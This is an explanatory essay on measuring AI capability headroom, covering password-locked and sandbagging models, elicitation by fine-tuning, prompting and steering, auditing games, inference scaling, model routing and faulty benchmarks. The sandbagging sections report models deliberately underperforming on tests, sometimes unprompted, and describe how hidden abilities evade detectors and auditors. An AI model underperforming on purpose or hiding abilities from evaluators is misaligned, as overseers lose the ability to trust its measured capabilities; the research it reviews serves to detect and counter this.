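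The 450-step training run in the first table above was small by this standard. With 128 problems per step and 8 solutions per problem, the model wrote 460,800 solutions. The verifier's verdicts contain at most one bit each, or 58 kilobytes in total. At a maximum of 8,192 tokens per solution, the model wrote at most 3.8 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size.

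Data alone can be misleading, however. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that learns from practice may need an enormous number of games to play well. It receives little information from outside and still acquires a skill it didn't have. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure leaves out the computing used to find the short program, so a tester should report that computing as well.

The 0.03% also understates the run's relative size, because most of the 15 trillion tokens had little to do with mathematics. A fair comparison needs a model that lacks only the skill in question. Zhang and colleagues built something close to this by varying how often a type of story problem appeared in pre-training. Reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems failed to teach the type when it made up 0.1% of the data or less, but worked well when it made up 1%, even on much longer problems of that type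 than the models had seen. Reinforcement learning taught the models to solve the longer problems, but it needed a foundation from pre-training that it couldn't build with that amount of training.

The amount of training required also determines who can use the ability. For an evaluator worried about attackers who can train a model themselves, the 18 points gained count as part of the model's headroom, because those attackers may easily have the resources for 460,800 practice solutions. A customer who can only write prompts can't get that improvement, so for her the base model's headroom is only what better prompts and sampling can achieve.

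## Whether a hidden ability can be told from a missing one

If a model still fails a test after fine-tuning, it may lack the ability, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out, and the score is the same either way. To find out how often elicitation misses an ability, researchers need test cases where they know the ability exists, much as a doctor would try a new blood test on patients with a confirmed disease. Natural cases are scarce because people usually learn of a hidden ability only after someone finds a way to reveal it.

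### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made their own test cases in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They call a capability hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester doesn't know which one. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so a tester may ask a model to translate French words like a professional but may not paste a French dictionary into the prompt.

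To lock a model, they fine-tuned it on two kinds of examples. When a question included a password, the example gave a strong model's answer. When the password was missing, it gave the answer of a much weaker model. A tester then tries to recover the strong performance without the password, and the score with the password shows how much there was to recover:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

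If a model scores 10% without its password, 70% with it, and 55% after elicitation without it, the tester has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden percentage points, or 75%.

*Password-locked models*, a post from Redwood Research, says such models are worth building because they show how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying" and how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

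Greenblatt and colleagues locked models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, on programming, competition mathematics, exam questions and explaining mistakes in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on the exam questions, which came from a multiple-choice benchmark called MMLU, took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is one of four letters and so contains at most 2 bits of information, far less than a page of working.

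The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed it but often remained well below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model seldom produced a correct solution to reward.

### *The Elicitation Game*

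In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game*. The models they released include locked versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included writing code and answering multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Some models had only an ordinary password lock. Others also went through circuit breaking, which trains a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it runs), as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. The researchers expected this to be harder to undo.

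Hofstätter and colleagues tested prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning. Prompting can mean few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question, or prefilling, which writes the first words of the model's reply so that it begins by committing to the correct answer. Activation steering changes the model's activations directly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability on the multiple-choice questions but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked in programming. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

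Later tests of the released models complicate that advice. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports the following scores for the Mistral models without the password. "Instruct" models are trained to follow instructions. Random guessing among four options would score 25%.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
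|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Prefilled reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |

On the ordinary locks, both kinds of prompting clearly beat fine-tuning, but the choice of training examples may explain the gap. Niyigaba and colleagues say they took their examples from MMLU, while the hidden ability was on WMDP. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that examples from a field outside the lock didn't work very well. The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points around the 28%. The table is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning on poorly matched examples is unreliable than that fine-tuning itself is weak.

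Le and colleagues got much better results from fine-tuning. They tested it on eleven models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that they had password-locked themselves, and it recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance. A share above 100% means that the model did slightly better after fine-tuning than it had with the password. Adding random noise to the parameters recovered at most 3%, although it sometimes helps when a model has merely been prompted to do badly.

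They also found that steering can work. Their method takes the average difference v between a model's activations with and without the password, scaled to length 1, and moves each activation h to a chosen position t along that direction:

new h = h − (h · v)v + tv

In one model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the position was about 61% of the way across, near 31, and then rose sharply. A common form of steering sets the position to 0, which is below that threshold, and it recovered only about a third of the hidden performance. Setting the position to 68 recovered 98%. A tester who moved the position too little would have seen little improvement and might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

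Across the eleven models, this steering method recovered 94% to 101%, about the same as fine-tuning. However, the comparison gives steering an advantage, because the target position came from running each model with its password. On hazardous-knowledge questions, a version that never used the password recovered only about 28%.

Le and colleagues also built their own circuit-broken model, and every method they tried on it failed, including fine-tuning, which recovered no more than 19%. With the password, the model was still within 4 points of its original accuracy, so the failure of all these methods did not show that it lacked the ability.

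### Why fine-tuning usually works, and what it needs

A prompt works only if it contains something the lock responds to, whereas fine-tuning changes the parameters that produce the bad answers. A password lock is a simple rule, so training can probably fit a correct example more easily by weakening that rule than by building a new skill. This would explain why one example can be enough, and why Greenblatt and colleagues could often unlock several subjects by training on one, even when each subject had its own password.

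Fine-tuning a model to reveal a hidden ability requires permission to train it, correct examples close to the task, and a model that can imitate them. Even when these conditions are met, prompting is worth trying. Niyigaba and colleagues told four larger models to underperform on MMLU and then fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on four correct examples. Fine-tuning beat few-shot prompting and prefilling on three of the models. On the fourth, Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning reached 57%, while few-shot prompting with five solved examples reached 73%.

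### Accidents, refusals and sandbagging

A capable model can score badly because the prompt was confusing or a tool broke. The improvements to prompts and scaffolds described earlier can fix these problems. A model can also score badly because it refuses, for example when safety training leads it to decline a question about pathogens. Refusals are usually easy to see in the transcript, and a developer can test a version of the model without that training.

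Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could train a model to do it to deceive auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a model could do it to pursue goals it acquired in training. Niyigaba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being told to. A password-locked model is only a stand-in for a sandbagging model, because it has learned to give worse answers under certain conditions but needn't have any aim in doing so.

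A remedy for one cause of underperformance can fail for another. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models to stop refusing requests did nothing to restore the scores of models that had learned to underperform.

### Catching a model that underperforms

Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a blind test of whether hidden abilities can be detected. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but it couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it declared fit for release was one of the two that underperformed.

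With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of the five right. Fine-tuning on one correct example restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the tasks where they had been underperforming. For one of them, the researchers showed this only after the game, because the team had run out of time.

However, harmless models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after seeing a single game, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. Even when a model was sandbagging, the size of its improvement could mislead. One such model gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so most of the gain from training can't have been ability that the password was hiding.

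Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers routinely train models on correct examples before measuring a dangerous ability. This training is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, but finding out whether the model is deceiving its developers still requires detection.

An older test, which psychologists use to detect faked memory loss, looks for scores worse than guessing would produce. On four-option questions, a person who knows nothing should get about 25% right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right out of 100 by guessing is about 1 in 7,000, so someone who does that badly almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. In Niyigaba and colleagues' study, one model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 6.5% on school science questions when told to underperform, which this test would catch.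 But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, so a score near chance doesn't rule out a hidden ability.

Other researchers look for signs inside the model. Niyigaba and colleagues found that related components became less strongly connected when models underperformed as instructed. This happened in all 16 of their comparisons, but the smallest drop was 0.31 percentage points, not much more than the 0.24-point change that rewording an honest prompt could cause. Le and colleagues built a detector that worked almost perfectly on a new subject, but did no better than guessing when the model had learned to underperform in a different way. An auditor who doesn't know how a model came to underperform therefore can't rely on such a detector.

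### From "we tried hard and it failed" to "it cannot"

A developer who wants to release a model may argue as follows:

1. The model scored badly on a dangerous task, even after serious elicitation.
2. The same elicitation recovers hidden ability in models known to have it.
3. If this model were hiding the ability, its hiding would be no harder to undo.
4. Therefore the model doesn't have the ability.

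This is an argument about probabilities, even if the conclusion sounds absolute. Let π be the probability, before elicitation, that the model has the ability, and let r be the chance that elicitation would reveal it if so. If elicitation never makes an incapable model pass, then after a failure

P(model has the ability) = π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

Suppose the probability that a model has a particular hidden ability, π, is 20%. If an attempt to elicit the ability has a 95% chance of revealing it when it exists (r), a failed attempt lowers the probability that the model has it to 1.2%. If r is only 50%, a failed attempt lowers it to 11%, which may be far too high for a dangerous ability. The case that the ability is missing therefore depends mainly on r, which researchers can measure only on models whose hidden abilities they planted.

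Hiding that researchers plant in a model may be easier to undo than hiding that arises naturally. In an experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained with a lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later through fine-tuning. Most password-locked models are locked later. They are also trained to do the task well whenever the password is present, which may make the ability unusually easy to recover. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist training, but they also note that it could be easier to catch if it reasons about its strategy in writing. Natural hiding could therefore be harder or easier to deal with than planted hiding, and experiments with planted locks can't show which.

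The shortage of good examples is a more serious problem, because it gets worse as models improve. Nobody can write a correct solution to a problem beyond human skill, so testers may have to use answers from a weaker model. The Llama 7B experiment suggests that training on such answers can leave much of the ability hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from an evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning can work without examples, but only if someone can judge the answers and the model sometimes succeeds, and open-ended research may meet neither condition.

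A developer who concludes that a model cannot do a task is also making a claim about procedures they haven't tried. Tests with password-locked models cover abilities that a prompt could bring out, but they don't estimate what the same model could do with new tools or much longer training.

A developer could strengthen the second premise by hiding an ability behind a password in a copy of the model it wants to release. A separate team without the password would try to recover the ability, using only the examples, computing power and time available in the real evaluation. The developer could then repeat the test with examples from steadily weaker models. If recovery fell from 95% to 50% as the examples got worse, the developer would have a rough idea of how much to trust a failed attempt to recover an ability on a task that no human can demonstrate.

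## Whether more attempts, more computing and several models should count

A tester can often raise a score just by using more computing, without improving the prompt or doing any further training. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts from which somebody picks one. The tester can also put the question to several models and use the best answer. All of these methods fit the definition of capability headroom, as long as the tester states the procedures and the budget. But a user who runs a hundred attempts has to choose among a hundred answers, whereas a longer run still gives her only one.

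### Finding the right answer among many

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguished between coverage and precision, both of which repeated attempts require. Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, which is pass@k averaged over a benchmark. Precision is how often someone can pick out a correct attempt from the rest.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same scaffold solved 26.7% for $51.

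These gains were usable because each software problem came with tests that a program could run on every attempt. Brown and colleagues also tried methods for choosing an answer to competition mathematics problems without an answer key. With 10,000 attempts per problem instead of 100, the share of problems that a small Llama 3 model solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which these methods chose the right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

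One of those methods was a majority vote, which fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 20% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. The other methods used a reward model, which is trained to score answers, but it couldn't reliably find the rare correct ones either.

Most of the correct answers weren't lucky guesses, though. Brown and colleagues read 105 school mathematics solutions that the automatic marking had counted as correct, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. A better verifier could therefore have recovered some of the lost ability.

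How good the verifier has to be depends on how rare the correct answers are. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, 90% of the answers it accepts are correct for a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts, but only 17% for one that succeeds on 1%. More attempts don't raise these percentages, because they add wrong answers that pass as well as correct ones. A verifier that works well on easy problems may therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where repeated attempts add the most coverage.

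Such mistakes also occur in software tests. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code, although removing those problems hardly changed their results. They also checked 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected supposedly correct solutions.

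### One long run or several short ones

A tester with a fixed amount of computing has to decide how to divide it between revising answers and making separate attempts. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model to revise its own answers and compared ways of using inference compute on competition mathematics. Revision tended to help most on easier questions, where the first answer was often nearly right. Harder questions needed a wider search, with separate attempts at different approaches.

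Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty and chose the best strategy for each level. This did as well as best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one a verifier rates highest, with about a quarter of the computing. However, they judged difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each question and didn't count the computing those attempts used, so the saving is what someone would get if they already knew how hard each question was.

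They also compared a small model given extra inference compute with a model 14 times larger, using the same total computing for both. The small model could do better on questions that it already solved some of the time. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of the computing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of ten needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. MIRI also finds that scores level off beyond some number of tokens, so developers can't keep replacing training compute with inference compute indefinitely.

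Current models make better use of long runs than older ones did. McFadyen and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long run with ten short runs totalling the same number of tokens. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 points |
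| TerminalBench (work in a command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 points |

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with one long run, though that comparison used only 12 problems.

The largest gain, on HealthBench, is also the hardest to use. The benchmark marks medical answers against criteria written by physicians, and a patient with ten different answers has no such criteria for choosing among them. McFadyen and colleagues also rescored their runs by the first or last answer the model gave, instead of the best. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot,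 a model that picked among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### How far longer runs go

Longer runs matter most when a task takes many steps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further point took more tokens than the last.

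AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that a larger token budget also lengthens the time horizon, which is the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. It also grows about 60% faster from one model to the next with the larger budget, so a doubling time of five months would become about three.

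The likely reason is that long tasks need many tokens even when nothing goes wrong. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a model is stopped at 10 million tokens, its failure is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't finish with more. AISI was still seeing progress on such tests at 100 million.

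This is a strong case for counting longer runs as headroom. An attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so he doesn't need an examiner to choose among his results. Longer runs are also fairly cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

Irregular, a company that tests AI security with the institute, proposes choosing a budget by measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. But a tester looking for the most a model can do needs a larger budget than the one with the lowest cost per success.

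### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős*, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, gives clear evidence of what extra spending achieves. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, picked 68 unsolved conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

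A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean is an almost ideal verifier because a wrong proof has practically no chance of passing. But requiring Lean can hide ability when a model finds a correct argument and can't translate it in time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI model's 18-page proof grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean.

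Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different scaffold settings. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the first two every time, so repetition added nothing. The other three needed longer attempts, since each solution cost more than $300. Repetition also helped with these three, since some attempts failed.

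Astra's benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, at about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and the three additional solutions cost more than $60,000 each. Astra's score is 3% (2 of 68) in the benchmark run and 7% (5 of 68) over all attempts. Only the 3% is comparable with the other models' scores, because those models didn't get the additional attempts.

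The program that enforced the $300 limit undercounted Astra's costs. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the program used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts therefore continued until they had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded a solution to conjecture 1 because it had cost $405 in the benchmark run. The $20,000 is about what 68 attempts would cost at $300 each. At the actual costs, the run comes to about $37,000.

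Adamczewski and Bloom also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all of them failed. At 95% confidence, three failures on one conjecture are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%. But if all 56 conjectures had the same success rate, 172 failures would put that rate below about 2%. A few more attempts of the same kind would probably add few solutions.

Companies seldom publish such figures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." For example, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that an OpenAI researcher acknowledged the company had also tried other major problems without success. OpenAI didn't say how many, or what the failures cost.

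Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. TNW reported that those proofs came from an unreleased OpenAI model. The proofs show that AI could solve more of the conjectures, but they don't add to Astra's headroom.

### Choosing the best model for each question

Using several models can solve problems that one model fails to solve in repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written when GPT-5 was new, reports that the share of problems GPT-5 had solved at least once levelled off below 50% over 32 runs. Counting every problem that any model had solved on any run raised the share to 57%.

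In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale. They gave 21 models the questions from 16 benchmarks, and each model answered every question ten times. They compared the best single model on each benchmark with an ideal choice of model for each question, meaning the one with the highest true chance of answering it correctly. They also measured how well a perfect judge would do by picking a correct answer from all those given, whenever there was one.

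| Procedure | Mean accuracy | Mean cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 82.4% | – |
| Ideal choice of model, one answer | 88.8% | 53.7% |
| One answer from every model, perfect judge | 91.7% | 66.1% |
| Ten answers from every model, perfect judge | 95.2% | 82.4% |

The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance", misdescribes the last row, where 82% is the reduction in errors, not a share of performance. By coincidence, the best single models' mean accuracy is also 82.4%. Those models reached 87% of the best score in the table, so the ordinary tests missed 13% by the most generous procedure and 7% with ideal model choice.

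Even as error reductions, the figures look larger than they might, because Fowler and colleagues calculated a percentage for each benchmark and then averaged the percentages. On one set of Python problems, ideal model choice raises accuracy from 97.4% to 99.5%, a gain of about 2 points that removes 80% of the errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it adds 8 points but removes only 14% of the errors. If the reduction is calculated from the mean accuracies instead, ideal choice cuts errors by 36%, from 17.6% to 11.2%. Ten answers from every model and a perfect judge cut them by 73%, to 4.8%.

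Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that the 82% also depends on a judge that never errs and costs nothing. Having 21 models answer each question ten times produces 210 answers, at an average cost of $9.34 per question, compared with $0.17 for the best single model. According to the abstract, the study compares performance at matched cost, but this result costs about 55 times as much.

Reaching the 54% doesn't require a judge, but it does require knowing in advance which model will do best. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, examined how much of that advantage a real program can get. A router trained to choose a model from the question's wording and subject captured only about 9% of the possible gain, and the true figure could be zero. If a router captured 9% of Fowler and colleagues' 6.4 points, accuracy would rise by about 0.6 points. A more sophisticated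 router might do better, but no router can help with questions that all the models fail, and the best models of 2026 increasingly fail on the same ones. Fowler and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Routing may be more useful for saving money. Fowler and colleagues calculate that an ideal router could match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. A real router would save less, but it could still save some by recognising easy questions and sending them to a cheap model.

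All eleven authors list Martian as an affiliation, and Martian sells model routing. SiliconANGLE's *Martian debuts novel AI model mapping technology* (2023) covered the launch of its Model Router, and the company's profile in G2's *About Martian* still promotes it. Routing is a valuable market. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which gives access to hundreds of models, for more than $8 billion. This commercial interest is a reason to read the headline figure carefully, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

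### Luck that looks like ability

Picking the best of many measured results tends to overstate capability, because the best result is partly luck. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and each answers it ten times. The top scorer will get about 8 right, which suggests 80% accuracy, but it should be expected to get only about 5 of its next ten answers right.

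Fowler and colleagues give an approximate formula for this bias when all the models are equally good:

bias ≈ σ √(2 ln L / G)

L is the number of models, G is the number of answers from each, and σ is the standard deviation of the score of a single answer. With L = 21, G = 10 and σ = 0.1,

bias ≈ 0.1 × √(2 × 3.04 / 10) ≈ 0.1 × 0.78 ≈ 0.08

The best model would therefore seem about 8 percentage points better than it is. The formula somewhat overestimates this bias for so few models, and the exact figure for normally distributed scores is about 6 points. Halving the bias takes four times as many answers per model.

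Fowler and colleagues corrected for the bias by measuring how the apparent score changed with the number of answers and estimating what it would be with unlimited answers. The correction lowered mean accuracy under ideal model choice by only 0.6 points, from 89.4% to 88.8%, although it was 4.5 points on one programming benchmark. The average correction was small partly because most models were fairly consistent, getting a given question right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, so luck had little effect on their scores. The estimate is uncertain because their simulations suggest that the simplest version of the method needs about 50 answers per model, and they had ten. Still, selection bias doesn't seem to explain much of the 54%.

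A perfect judge creates a different problem, because it turns lucky guesses into successes. On a question with four options, someone who guesses blindly has a 25% chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct guess in ten is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, Fowler and colleagues' models together reach 100% when each answers once and a judge picks out any correct answer. The models do know some science, since the best one scores 94% by itself. But if 21 people each guessed at random, at least one would choose the correct option 99.8% of the time, so the same judge would get almost the same score from guessers. A judge who can mark all four options correctly could also answer the questions without the models.

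Luck is a much weaker explanation for the programming results. On BigCodeBench, accuracy rises from 35.8% for the best single model to 77.5% with ten answers from every model. Some of those programs may pass only because the tests are faulty, but the models still had to write something close to a solution.

### When extra attempts are real headroom

Extra attempts are real headroom when someone can check the answers and the tester states what they cost. Without a check, a correct answer among a hundred wrong ones is no use to the person who asked. Without a cost, a reader can't tell whether the result is within reach of a student or only of a large company. The cost has to include the failed attempts and the checking:

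cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 2% of the time. If a program checks the answers for free, a success costs $50 on average. If an expert has to spend an hour on each answer, at $100 an hour, a success costs $5,050, and making the model cheaper would hardly reduce that. At the same success rate, the model therefore has useful headroom on a problem that Lean can check, but perhaps none on one that only an expert can judge.

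Like the pass@k formula, this one applies to a single problem or to problems of similar difficulty, not to a benchmark average.

Counting the result of a single long run needs less justification, because the model gives one answer and the user doesn't have to choose. The tester should still state the token limit and whether the model found out during the run if its answers were correct. A gain from several models belongs to the group, and users can benefit from it if they have a verifier that can pick the right answer or a router that has been shown to work on unseen questions.

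## Where benchmarks stop being able to measure improvement

Longer runs and extra attempts can raise a model's score only while the test still contains questions that the model gets wrong. Near the top of a benchmark, a large improvement in the model may add one point to its score, or none. The gap between a score and 100% is only the number of points left on the test, and faulty questions can make some of those points unreachable. People often mistake this gap for ability that the model has yet to show.

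### How faulty questions lower the ceiling

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong for 100 of them. Someone who solves every question correctly would score about 90%. A model that scores 88% can therefore gain only about 2 points by solving more questions correctly, even though its score is 12 points short of 100%.

In general, let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the share of sound questions that the model gets right, and g the chance that its answer to a faulty question happens to match the wrong key. Then

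score = a(1 − e) + ge

With e = 0.1 and g = 0, a score of 88% means a is about 97.8%. The faulty questions also make models look more alike, since a 10-point difference in a becomes a 9-point difference in the score.

A model that saw the answer key during training may repeat the key's mistakes, which pushes g towards 1. It could then score above 90%, which a model that answered every question correctly could not do. A score above a benchmark's known ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect that the answers leaked into the model's training data.

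A better procedure could add at most 2 points on this test, even if it let the model solve far harder problems than any in the set, so the 2 points don't measure the model's headroom either. A model that scores 50% may have no headroom, if nothing anyone tries can raise its score.

### What audits of the questions found

FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, had many more faults than the invented benchmark above. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. The update addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The reference site systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Tier 4,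 the hardest, shrank from 50 problems to 43.

The 42% comes from Epoch AI's review of the whole benchmark, not just a sample. A perfect solver could still have scored above 58% on the old version, because some corrections changed the wording of a problem, and a model might have given the expected answer despite the bad wording. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the corrections raised all models' scores and left their ranking broadly the same. Some of the apparent lack of mathematical ability was therefore due to errors in the test.

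In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which are the most likely to have such faults. If 59.4% of all 500 problems were impossible, no model could score above about 41%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%.

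A better estimate counts only the faults that OpenAI found. They affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so the ceiling would be about 84% if the tests for those problems rejected every correct solution. Opus 4.6 would then have had about 3 points left instead of 19. The true ceiling could be higher, because a faulty test may reject some correct solutions and accept others. It could also be lower, because this audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

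Examining the problems that models fail helps find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because a lenient test passes wrong solutions and so keeps those problems out of the sample. An auditor who wants to know how far a score is wrong in either direction should draw problems at random from the whole benchmark.

In another 2026 audit, OpenAI found faults in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. These faults may explain why McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget raised scores on that benchmark by only 0.3 points, and that even ten separate runs solved only 70.1% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks reject correct work, the highest possible score is about 70%, and the models had almost nothing left to gain. Their unused capability in software could then be much larger than the small increase suggests. However, some of the faults may not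 block a correct solution, and the two groups may have used different selections of tasks.

### Forty-two problems out of 43

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which means that it solved all but one of the 43 problems. With so few problems, luck could easily have moved the score by several points. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

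Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of problems, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 42 successes in 43 problems, the interval runs from about 88% to 99.6%. It estimates Astra's success rate on a large pool of similar problems, assuming the 43 are like a random draw from that pool.

Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 in June with 88%, or about 38 problems. Astra's lead of four problems is weak evidence that it is better at such problems, though the lead looks large as a percentage. The evidence would be strongest if Astra had solved everything that Fable 5 did and four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, each of those four differences would be equally likely to favour either model, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴).

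The next model's score can't do much to settle the question, because it can beat Astra's by only one problem. Even if the model solved all 43, its true success rate could be as low as 93%, since 0.93⁴³ is about 0.05. Tier 4 is therefore saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

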